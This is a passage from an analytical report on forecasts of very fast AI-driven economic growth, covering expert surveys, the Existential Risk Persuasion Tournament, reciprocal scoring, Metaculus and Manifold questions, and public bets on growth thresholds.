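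McCluskey also doubted that the sample was representative. The researchers had listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, before removing duplicates, and 30 took part. He thought those who saw the least impact from AI might have been the most willing to spend hours on a survey. His worry is reasonable given how few took part, but nobody knows what the others would have answered, and people fascinated by AI's effects might equally have been more willing to respond.

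McCluskey's reasoning resembles the growth models in which machines can do everything. Those models depend heavily on the cost of the machines, and he doesn't estimate what a robot workforce would cost. His view was also extreme among superforecasters, none of whom gave a higher probability of rapid progress. But the economists also need to explain what would still hold growth to 3.5% in the late 2040s if AI can do most physical and mental work by 2030. Slow adoption alone hardly seems enough to explain it.

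### From American growth to a world threshold

The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it grew by 30% in a year while everyone else grew by 3%, world output would rise by just under 10%, which is below a 15% threshold. If these rates continued, the American share would increase, and world growth would pass 15% in the fifth year, but it would never reach 30%. So an economist could expect 30% growth in the United States and still answer no to many questions about whether world output growth will pass a threshold.

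World output usually grows faster than US output because poorer countries are catching up. It could rise by 15% even if US output rose by only 3%, provided other countries averaged 19%. Such growth abroad would be astonishing, but no forecast of US growth rules it out.

Five-year averages also hide short booms. One year of 30% growth and four of 2.5% average 7.5% a year, just above the top of the economists' 80% interval for the rapid scenario. If the boom year's growth is 15% instead, the average is 4.9%, well inside the interval. Growth can therefore pass a yearly threshold during five years whose average looks ordinary.

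The two forecast periods also leave out 2030 to 2044. One economist explained that growth would be fastest while businesses were adopting AI and would drop once they had finished. If the boom came between 2040 and 2045, the forecast for the following years should therefore be much lower. An economist who reasons this way could forecast 3% growth for the late 2040s and still expect 30% growth in 2042.

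## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people who disagreed about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Unlike the surveys of economists, the tournament included a question about whether world output would jump in a single year. The superforecasters' 2.75% and the experts' 19% come from this tournament. Only a fraction of the participants answered the growth question, and the gap between the two groups shrank when the institute asked more of them in a follow-up survey.

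### A question about 15% growth

The tournament's 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. According to a summary of the results by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, the organizers then put them into teams. Each team discussed its members' numbers, settled on a forecast and wrote up the strongest arguments for it and for higher and lower ones. Good arguments could win prizes. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, so their 19% is not an economists' forecast.

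The growth question was whether, by 2100, "global real GDP in a year" would "ever exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". The follow-up survey, from November 2022 to February 2023, repeated the question and added two about 2070. One concerned the same 15% jump. The other concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would. Hadshar reports these medians, with the number of people in brackets:

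| Group | Tournament: 15% growth by 2100 | Survey: 15% growth by 2100 | Survey: 15% growth by 2070 | Survey: AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) | 13% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) | 25% (59) |
| AI specialists among them | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) | 20% (23) |

The tournament column covers only people who also answered the survey. Including the other tournament participants leaves the superforecasters' figure at 2.75% and raises the experts' figure to 19%, though it probably adds only a few experts. On a comparable question about AGI, the full group of experts was at most 15 people.

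A median from ten people is very imprecise. Even if the ten were a random sample of experts, a 98% confidence interval for the wider group's median would run from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest. The AI specialists' median fell from 25% among five people to 5% among 23. The superforecasters' median barely changed when their number more than doubled, so it is much more reliable. In the larger survey, experts thought 15% growth by 2100 about three times as likely as superforecasters did, compared with seven times in the tournament. But the survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, so sample size may not be the only reason for the change.

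In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different set of experts could easily have given a different median, though neither fact makes these experts wrong.

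### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which forecasters with good track records are divided into two groups and each person predicts the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same.

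The obvious weakness is that forecasters could also all win by expecting each other to be lazy. If they all guess zero, for example, their forecasts match. Karger and colleagues show that this outcome disappears if forecasters know that at least one of them always works hard and expect everyone who works hard to reach the same answer.

They also give a model of what a forecaster will report. Suppose she cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize for matching others with weight π. Her best report is:

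f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

If a forecaster thinks the others have unbiased information much like her own, her estimate and the one she expects from them are the same, and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks there is a 40% chance of 15% growth and expects the others to put that chance at 3%, her best report, with equal weights on the two estimates, is 21.5%. The method works worst when experts openly disagree, as they do about AI.

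The tournament partly avoided this problem by asking people to predict others' forecasts as well as give their own. A dissenter could then state an unusual view and still predict the consensus correctly. But predicting a consensus is a different skill from predicting the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That would be good evidence for the low forecasts if the consensus is right, but people near a consensus may simply find it easier to predict.

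Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for matching the outcomes, offered a second group prizes for matching the forecasts of a superforecaster panel (reciprocal scoring), and told a third group that accuracy would not count. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. When the researchers scored whole probability distributions instead of central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring.

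So the method can make people try harder, at least over a few weeks. But the second group had to match superforecasters who were themselves competing to predict the real outcomes, which linked the exercise to those outcomes. No panel has such a link for a question about 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* therefore offers little evidence about accuracy over 78 years, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which argues for the method, acknowledges that the gains might be limited to the next one to five years.

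Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would not soon be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Some participants gave a more mundane explanation. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates known only by their usernames, and forgetting the details of a forecast by the time the replies came.

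### More likely by 2070 than by 2100

The survey's median forecasts are logically inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 15% jump a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although any jump before 2070 also falls before 2100. The drop is larger among experts, from 16% to 10%, and largest among AI specialists, from 15% to 5%.

Such a reversal can occur even if every forecaster is consistent, provided different people answer the two questions. In a small sample, one missing answer can be enough. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 4% and 10% for 2070, and would give 2%, 5% and 12% for 2100. If the third skips the 2100 question, the median falls from 4% for 2070 to 3.5% for 2100.

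That explanation requires different people to have answered the two questions, but 78 superforecasters answered each one. If they were the same 78, some of them must have contradicted themselves by giving 2100 a lower probability than 2070, because otherwise the median for 2100 could not have been lower. Perhaps only a few near the middle did so. For example, if three people answer 1%, 4% and 10% for 2070 and then 2%, 3% and 12% for 2100, only the second person is inconsistent, but the median falls from 4% to 3%.

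The wording of the questions probably contributed. The 2070 question called the event "transformative AI" and defined it as 15% growth, while the 2100 question asked about GDP and did not mention AI. Someone reading quickly might think about powerful AI when answering the first and past economic growth when answering the second. This makes little difference for the superforecasters, whose forecasts of 3% and 3.8% are both low, but for the AI specialists the wording affects the forecast more than an extra thirty years does.

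Probabilities this low may also depend on the answer format. In a survey of the public held alongside the tournament, respondents gave estimates of the risk of human extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect the tournament's participants less, which seems likely, but no one had tested this on them.

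### Human-level AI without fast growth

Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by then. If all of that growth came from AGI, the chance of growth given AGI would be 3.8/13, or about 29%. The same division gives 64% for all experts, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks. The experts' forecast for growth is about four times the superforecasters' because they think AGI is about twice as likely, and fast growth about twice as likely if AGI comes.

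The 29% is surprisingly low for AI that is cheap and can fully replace human labor, because standard growth models usually produce explosive growth under those conditions. Timing may explain part of this, since AGI that arrives in 2068 has only two years to affect the statistics. The superforecasters may also have expected regulation or shortages to limit growth.

The gap is much wider with a looser test of AGI. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with their 2.75% chance of a year with 15% growth, this implies at most about a 4% chance of such a year given that kind of AI, even with decades for it to spread. The 4% and 29% figures are hard to reconcile unless the forecasters thought Bostrom would accept a far weaker system than the survey described.

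### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers.

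Wave 10, held from June 16 to July 7, 2026, asked about growth in 2050 under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' medians for the rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks:

| Economies | Recent growth per year | Median for 2050 | One-in-ten chance of at least |
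|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | about 2% over two decades | 5% | 10% |
| Emerging and developing | nearly 6% in the 2000s, 4.4% in 2025 | close to 6% | 11% |

Together the two groups make up the world, so these figures are more useful for a world threshold than forecasts for the United States. World growth is a weighted average of the two groups' rates, so the medians imply growth of between 5% and 6%. Output would then double every 12 to 14 years, far slower than a four-year doubling. Even if both groups grew at their one-in-ten rates, the world would grow by 10% to 11%, short of the tournament's 15%.

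The panel expects rapid AI to add much more to growth in rich countries than in poor ones. Some respondents argued that poor countries have traditionally grown by moving workers into more productive jobs, and that AI could close off this route. Robots could also bring manufacturing back to rich countries. If these respondents are right, a boom in rich countries would raise world output by less than its size suggests.

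The 5% is close to the roughly 4% that experts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected for the United States with rapid progress. Neither figure gives a probability for 15% growth. A median expert who sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth could put the chance of 15% growth anywhere from almost zero to 10%. The forecasts also cover 2050 alone, whereas the tournament asked about any year before 2100, so they would miss a boom that ended before 2050.

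The panel can forecast modest growth and still expect AI to be important. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median year is 2050. This AGI need only do non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a person, so it could exist without the cheap machine labor that produces explosive growth in economic models.

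On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at least as a "technology of the millennium", on the level of agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. That is close to the original meaning of transformative AI. Many of these experts evidently think AI could have such an impact without 20% or 30% growth, as the Industrial Revolution did.

### The dispute over the scenario question

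Turning the growth forecasts for rapid progress into an unconditional forecast requires the probability of rapid progress. The panel's first wave seemed to provide that probability. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030 and the slow one a 28% chance.

The question had actually asked what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Critics objected in November 2025 that a scenario can be the best match without happening as described, and that there was no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, which already had AI doing half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. A researcher at the institute replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level, and that the scenarios were never meant to cover extreme outcomes.

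The more serious objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that the panel will split 70 to 30 in favor of moderate. The correct answer for the rapid scenario is 30%, even though this forecaster sees no chance that most panelists will choose it. Another forecaster might see a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of hardly any. That person could enter either 51%, which is the average share, or 100%, which is the most likely share. Vote shares equal probabilities only if the panel will be nearly unanimous whatever happens and respondents enter averages.

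The researcher initially defended the numbers as probabilities, arguing that asking about other panelists' judgments made it possible to reward accuracy. By early December the institute had changed its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

The correction was right. The 23% is a predicted vote share from a survey a year older than Wave 10, so multiplying it by the one-in-ten chance from Wave 10 to get 2.3% does not give the chance that rapid AI progress leads to growth of at least 10% in advanced economies in 2050. The correction does not affect the forecasts of growth given rapid progress, because they do not depend on that vote share.

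### What short-run records can establish

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and experts in the field had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

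The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also found that AI's scores exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations for the late 2025 wave. In spring 2026, experts' median forecast was that AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

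These errors are a reason to move the superforecasters' AI forecasts toward earlier dates, but they do not show that the same people underestimate growth. Participants also overestimated progress in green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did. Forecasting an advance in the laboratory is different from forecasting its spread through the economy, and 15% growth requires both the advance and its spread. If the superforecasters doubled their 13% probability of AGI by 2070 and still gave fast growth a 29% chance of following, their probability of fast growth would rise only to about 7.5%.

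We also can't use the records to decide which group to trust. Over all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no significant correlation with views about long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Such a rule does well when most quantities move slowly, but under it a 15% jump in world output would have almost no chance. Its success over two or three years is no evidence about whether such a jump will happen in the next seventy-five.

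The next large batch of tournament questions will settle in 2030. It includes questions about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. These come closer to measuring AI's effect on an economy than mathematics scores do.

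## Questions on forecasting platforms

The tournament collected its forecasts over a few months. On Metaculus and Manifold, questions stay open for years, and anyone with an account can answer them or change an earlier answer, so these sites supply many of the most recent probabilities for very fast growth. But few people answer these particular questions, and most of those who do won't learn for decades whether they were right.

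### Jumps, doublings and averages

The most direct questions are about growth in a single year. The Metaculus question with the 58% forecast assumes human-level AI, while Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single* (the version ending before 2043) makes no assumption about AI. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* is about this century's fastest year, and the middle half of users' forecast distribution ran from 7.2% to 28.9% in August 2026. Even 7.2% would beat the modern record, which *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* puts at about 6.6%, in 1964. The distribution has a quarter of its probability above 28.9%, which implies a slightly smaller chance that growth reaches 30% in at least one year this century.

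Some questions are about doublings of world output, which require sustained fast growth. WilliamKiely's question is about a four-year doubling before 2050. Other questions, such as Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), are about whether a slower doubling will come before a faster one.

Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) requires output to grow about 1.8-fold in a decade. Averaging over ten years filters out short booms. For example, one year of 30% growth and nine of 3% average only 5.4%. Ten years of 6.1% growth would pass the threshold, although no single year came close to 15%.

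| Event | Deadline | Forecasters | Reading | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: a year of 30% growth, if human-level AI arrives | 15 years after the AI | 174 | 58% | October 2025 |
| Manifold: output above 130% of its earlier peak | before 2027 | 19 | 3% | July 2025 |
| Manifold: the same | before 2035 | 44 (May 2025) | 24% | February 2026 |
| Manifold: the same | before 2043 | 30 | 45% | July 2025 |
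| Metaculus: output doubles in four years | before 2050 | 92 | 43% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | resolves in 2050 | 222 | 57% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | resolves at the end of 2049 | 45 | 61% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus: ten-year average growth above 6% | none before 2170 | 36 | median December 2052 | June 2025 |
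| Metaculus: growth in the century's fastest year | 2100 | 52 | median 11.3% | August 2026 |

Forecasts of the level of output are more informative than forecasts of whether it will pass a single threshold. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) was $348 trillion in 2020 dollars. Forecasters on a question listed beside RyanBeck's put 2025 output at $101 trillion in the same dollars, so the median implies average growth of 5.8% a year. The quartiles, $191 trillion and $1,115 trillion, imply 2.9% and 11.5%. Forecasters gave a 5.4% chance to output above $100,000 trillion, which would take average growth of about 37% a year, and nearly as high a chance, 4.6%, to output below $50 trillion, about half the 2025 level.

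Some questions count from the arrival of AGI instead of setting a calendar date. In early 2025, the median Metaculus forecast was that world output would first exceed every earlier year's by 25% about four years after AGI, with a one-in-four chance that this would happen at least two years before AGI. In 2026, 35 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 7.4% for average yearly growth "five years after AGI". If that average covers the five years following AGI, the two medians are consistent, because one year of 25% growth and four of 3% average 7.1%.

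### One criterion, clause by clause

The rule for Manifold's 2043 market is more careful than most, but several of its phrases could decide a close case.

It defines world product as the combined gross national product of all countries, at market value. Using national rather than domestic product shouldn't matter for a world total. The choice of exchange rates might matter, and the rule doesn't mention them. "Market value" suggests market rates, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude the purchasing power parity figures that the World Bank and the IMF also publish.

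Growth since the previous peak can also be uncertain. A commenter on the Manifold market for 2035 thought it was only 2.6% in 2021, compared with 3.5% on the World Bank's purchasing-power figures. A difference of about one percentage point doesn't matter at these rates, but it could decide how the question resolves if growth were close to 30%.

A single report from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or "an alternative highly credible institution" is enough to settle the question, which makes a yes more likely. Suppose true growth is 28%, and each of the three named institutions makes an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. Each then has a 16% chance of reporting more than 30%, but the chance that at least one does is 40%. In practice they all rely on many of the same national statistics, so the difference would be smaller.

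The market's rules conflict over the year 2042. The main condition covers any year before 2043, so a jump in 2042 would qualify. But the market resolves as no if no such increase "is recorded before 2043", and no institution will have complete figures for 2042 by then.

Finally, the author's right to exclude unreliable sources sensibly protects against an obvious error or an invented statistic. But the rule doesn't specify what makes a figure unreliable, and the author, Matthew Barnett, has a bet with Bryan Caplan on the same event. Even if he judges the market fairly, traders have to forecast his judgment as well as the world economy.

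Metaculus staff usually decide how its questions resolve. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, they try to replace a defunct or inadequate data source with an equivalent one, and they can cancel a question if its wording doesn't cover what happened or declare the answer ambiguous if the facts remain unclear. For a few important questions, Metaculus names a person or panel in advance to decide. These rules should prevent many absurd results, but forecasters on a question that resolves in 2050 can't know which data series the staff will use.

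### The order of the doublings

The question with the most forecasters in the table is also the hardest to interpret. It uses Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, from his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected weaker AI that could raise annual growth to perhaps 50% to arrive years before AI that could double world output in a year. At 50% a year, output more than doubles in two years, so even a short period of such growth would complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages.

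In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a much more abrupt change, went through the essay passage by passage and then debated it with its author, Paul Christiano. The passages in Yudkowsky and Christiano show that they mainly disagree about how much weaker AI will change the world before superintelligent AI arrives, not about what superintelligent AI will do. The order of the doublings is supposed to measure that earlier change.

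The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise the test would be almost meaningless, because any four-year period that ends with a one-year doubling normally contains a doubling too. Here is how the criterion applies to four possible paths:

| Yearly growth | Growth over the four years before the one-year doubling | Four-year doubling first? |
|---|---|---|
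| 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, then 100% | 157% | Yes |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 80%, then 100% | 97% | No |
| 25% every year | No one-year doubling | Probably yes |
| 3% every year | No one-year doubling | Unclear |

In the second case, the world gets a year of 80% growth as a warning, but the case still counts as a fast takeoff under the criterion. That classification seems harsh, but any cutoff would produce some cases like it.

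The last two cases are a bigger problem. If output grows by 25% a year and never doubles within a single year, it still doubles within four, so yes seems the natural answer. If growth stays at 3%, neither doubling happens. A literal reader would answer no, which puts a world of ordinary growth in the same category as a sudden explosion. Someone who thinks the question is about which of two kinds of takeoff will happen would say it has no answer.

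The forecasts suggest that many users take the second view. On the literal reading, a yes by 2050 requires a four-year doubling by 2050, so its probability can't exceed the 43% that users give to such a doubling. Yet the forecast for the order question is 57%. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap. But the figures are consistent if the 57% assumes that some fast doubling happens. Multiplying it by 43% then gives about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, leaving 18% for a fast one and 57% for neither. On this reading, quoting 57% as the probability of a slow takeoff more than doubles the correct figure.

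People who expect an abrupt takeoff have another reason to think a yes unlikely, since it requires several things to happen in sequence. AI must become useful enough to transform the economy while it is still far from superintelligent. Companies must use it on a huge scale, governments must let them, and researchers must not reach superintelligence before output has doubled. On the stricter reading, a one-year doubling must then follow. If these five steps are independent and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%. But they probably aren't independent. AI that could double the economy would give companies and governments strong reasons to use it, so later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

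It is also unclear how the question would resolve if superintelligent AI killed everyone before either doubling was complete. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* jokes that GDP would still work as a measure if somebody could price the technologies the AIs then built for themselves.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus keeps each user's latest forecast and numbers them from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the community prediction is the weighted median. If 92 users have forecasts, the newest twelve have just over half of the total weight. The median can therefore respond to news, but one extreme answer can't move it far.

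The method works less well on questions that people rarely revisit, because the weights depend on the order of the forecasts and not on their age. If nobody has made a forecast for three years, a three-year-old forecast still gets the highest weight. Metaculus partly deals with this by withdrawing a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it, though users can change that percentage. This protects least against stale forecasts on the longest questions. The default period is eleven months for the four-year doubling, which is open to forecasts from October 2020 until January 2030, and ten years for RyanBeck's question, which closes in 2123.

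Forecasters can also disagree widely around a median. In December 2024 the median forecast on WilliamKiely's question was 34%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 50%. By October 2025 the median had risen to 43%, with only one more forecaster. When answers are this spread out, a few revisions near the middle can move the median a long way. In June 2025 Metaculus announced changes to the automatic withdrawal of forecasts, so expired forecasts may account for some of the rise.

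Metaculus has a good record on shorter-term questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score, or average squared error, of 0.108. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. This is a reason to take Metaculus seriously when it covers an election or next year's inflation, but skill at questions that resolved by 2021 may not carry over to forecasting world output in 2050.

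### How Manifold's prices form

On Manifold, traders buy yes or no shares with play money, and new users get 1,000 units. A yes share pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 0.45, someone who thinks the chance is above 45% expects to profit by buying yes, and each yes purchase pushes the price up. The price should settle where traders no longer expect a profit from buying either side.

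Long waits weaken traders' incentive to correct prices. In July 2025 a no share in the 2043 market cost 0.55. A trader who was certain of no would have had to wait about 17.5 years to receive 1 unit, a return of 3.5% a year. Anyone who could earn more on short-term markets had little reason to correct the price, even if they thought the implied 45% chance of yes was far too high. A yes share can pay much earlier, as soon as a jump appears in the statistics. Waiting therefore discourages skeptics more than believers, which probably pushes the yes price up.

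Very low probabilities have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Manifold market for 2027, a "no" share cost 0.97, so a correct trader could gain only about 3% after roughly a year and a half. According to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), a Manifold user noticed that it is hard for prices to get close to 100%, and users went on to build structured loans and recreated the 2008 financial crash in play money.

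The forecasts can be absurd. In Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000% in a single*, 14 traders in April 2025 gave a 3% chance that output would grow about a hundredfold in one year before 2027, the same probability that Manifold traders gave in July to growth of 30%. For the 2035 deadline, the prices were 14% for a hundredfold year and 25% for a 30% year, which implies that if the world has a 30% year by then, it will more likely than not have a hundredfold year too.

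Other prices are inconsistent with each other. In February 2026, the markets listed beside Manifold's *Global GDP growth rate below 2.5% in 2025* gave a rise or fall of at least 10% in world GDP a 63% chance within 15 years and a 62% chance within 20. The same list gave a 58% chance of growth above 21% in some year this century, up from 28% on Manifold in September 2025. A few large purchases seem a likelier explanation for that increase than important new information.

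Real money would attract more people to correct such mistakes, though it would not shorten the wait.

### Rewards that come late or never

Forecasters on Metaculus earn points instead of shares. The worked examples in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* follow this formula for a yes-or-no question:

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An answer of 50% scores zero, and an answer of 80% scores 68 if it proves right and −132 if it proves wrong. Forecasters maximize their expected score by entering the probability they believe is correct.

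Forecasting platforms also give users little reason to work hard on a distant question. Suppose a week of research on the four-year doubling would change a user's estimate from 43% to 60%. The user would then expect to gain about 8 points on average by entering 60% instead of 43%. The user wouldn't receive those points until 2050, while the same week spent on questions about next month could improve a dozen scores almost at once. The question also stops taking forecasts in 2030, so nobody can use the following twenty years of evidence to improve an answer.

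Metaculus averages scores over the whole time that a question is scheduled to stay open. If the event happens early, the score for the remaining time counts as zero. Without this rule, users could gain by entering a high probability at the start, when only a yes can settle the question, and lowering it as the deadline approached. The rule also gives someone who correctly predicts an early boom a smaller score than might seem fair.

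Some forecasters would never collect anything. One trader commented on the 2043 market that growth of 30% "would be the end of humankind". Someone who believes this and cares only about points or profit should ignore the futures in which nobody is left to enjoy them. The best forecast to enter is then:

P(yes and people survive) / P(people survive)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of 30% growth at 40%, thinks a quarter of those cases end in extinction before anyone settles the question, and sees no other risk of extinction. The formula gives 0.30/0.90, or 33%, which is seven points below the forecaster's real belief. People who answer out of curiosity or public spirit may enter 40% instead.

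It is hard to estimate how much this lowers the published figures. In 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, and a risk that small would hardly affect a growth forecast. But the same problem affects that figure even more, because no one who predicted extinction could collect the points for being right.

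## Public bets on very fast growth

A few people have bet real money on very fast growth, against opponents who helped write the terms. Matthew Barnett, who wrote Manifold's 2043 question, made two bets in 2023, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan later made another with Holden Karnofsky. The largest bet was made in August 2026 between a side that includes the philosopher William MacAskill and one that includes the economist Benjamin Moll.

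| Bet | Fast growth side wins if | Deadline | Its stake | Opposing stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | world output or primary energy use passes 130% of its earlier yearly peak | January 1, 2043 | $1,000 in an index fund | $4,000 in the same fund |
| Barnett and Caplan | world output passes 130% of its earlier yearly peak | January 1, 2043 | $500 in an index fund | $2,000 in the same fund |
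| Karnofsky and Caplan | world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it | end of 2044 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side | US output per person is 15% above its peak of at least a year earlier | last quarter of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 |

Sanders and Caplan both offered Barnett four-to-one odds. Caplan's bet depended on output alone, but Barnett could also win Sanders's bet through energy use, so Sanders gave him the better deal.

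Barnett argues, in a passage Caplan quotes in Bet On It, that factories can produce computing hardware much faster than people can raise children, and that copying software costs very little. An AI workforce could therefore expand quickly unless people coordinated to slow it down. Caplan replies that people overestimate the importance of any technology while they are thinking about it, and that hundreds of bottlenecks stand in the way. He considers the political ones the worst, and asks how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. Doubling is a much harder target than the 30% rise that would lose him the bet. Slow permits would hinder 30% growth too, but less so if a few permissive countries could do most of the building.

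The bet with Karnofsky covers a wider range of outcomes. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad, so he wins in either case. A fourfold rise in twenty years takes average growth of 7.2% a year, which is above the modern record for a single year. It doesn't require a year of 15% growth, but growth has to be much faster if it picks up late. If it stays at 3% until 2039, output has to grow by almost 21% a year for the next five years. If the world has one year of 30% growth and nineteen of 3%, Caplan would owe Barnett money but collect from Karnofsky, because output would end at only 2.3 times its 2024 level.

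### The bet on American output per person

Moll proposed the 2026 bet on the social network X on August 14, and the parties settled the terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists three separate bets at the same odds. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

Others soon took part. In a September 1 post quoted in Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026), Moll announced that the economist Alex Imas had joined his side, that Albanie had raised his stake, and that the total had reached $425,000. Imas and Albanie both work at Google DeepMind. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that by November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson was on Moll's, and that Moll stood to lose $80,000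 or win $20,000.

The fast growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the previous peak. The peak is the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier, so the figure for the second quarter of 2030 is compared with the highest one up to the second quarter of 2029. Without that one-year gap, a steady boom would win the bet only if GDP per person rose 15% in a single quarter.

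The invented figures below show how the rule works. Each arrow goes from a quarter in the first year to the same quarter in the second. No quarter before the first year was above 100.

| Quarter | Boom | Growth over peak | Slump and recovery | Growth over same quarter a year earlier | Growth over peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 → 106 | 6.0% | 100 → 90 | −10.0% | −10.0% |
| Second | 101 → 110 | 8.9% | 94 → 96 | 2.1% | −4.0% |
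| Third | 102 → 115 | 12.7% | 86 → 100 | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| Fourth | 103 → 120 | 16.5% | 84 → 102 | 21.4% | 2.0% |

The boom meets the bet's conditions in its fourth quarter. Growth over the year-earlier quarter reaches a higher rate in the recovery, but output never rises more than 2% above its old peak, so the recovery doesn't count. Moll added this rule to exclude rebounds like the one after Covid-19.

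Quarterly figures also make the target easier to reach than yearly ones would. In the boom, average output is 101.5 in the first year and 112.75 in the second, a rise of only 11.1%. MacAskill's side would collect its money while a question about calendar years was still open.

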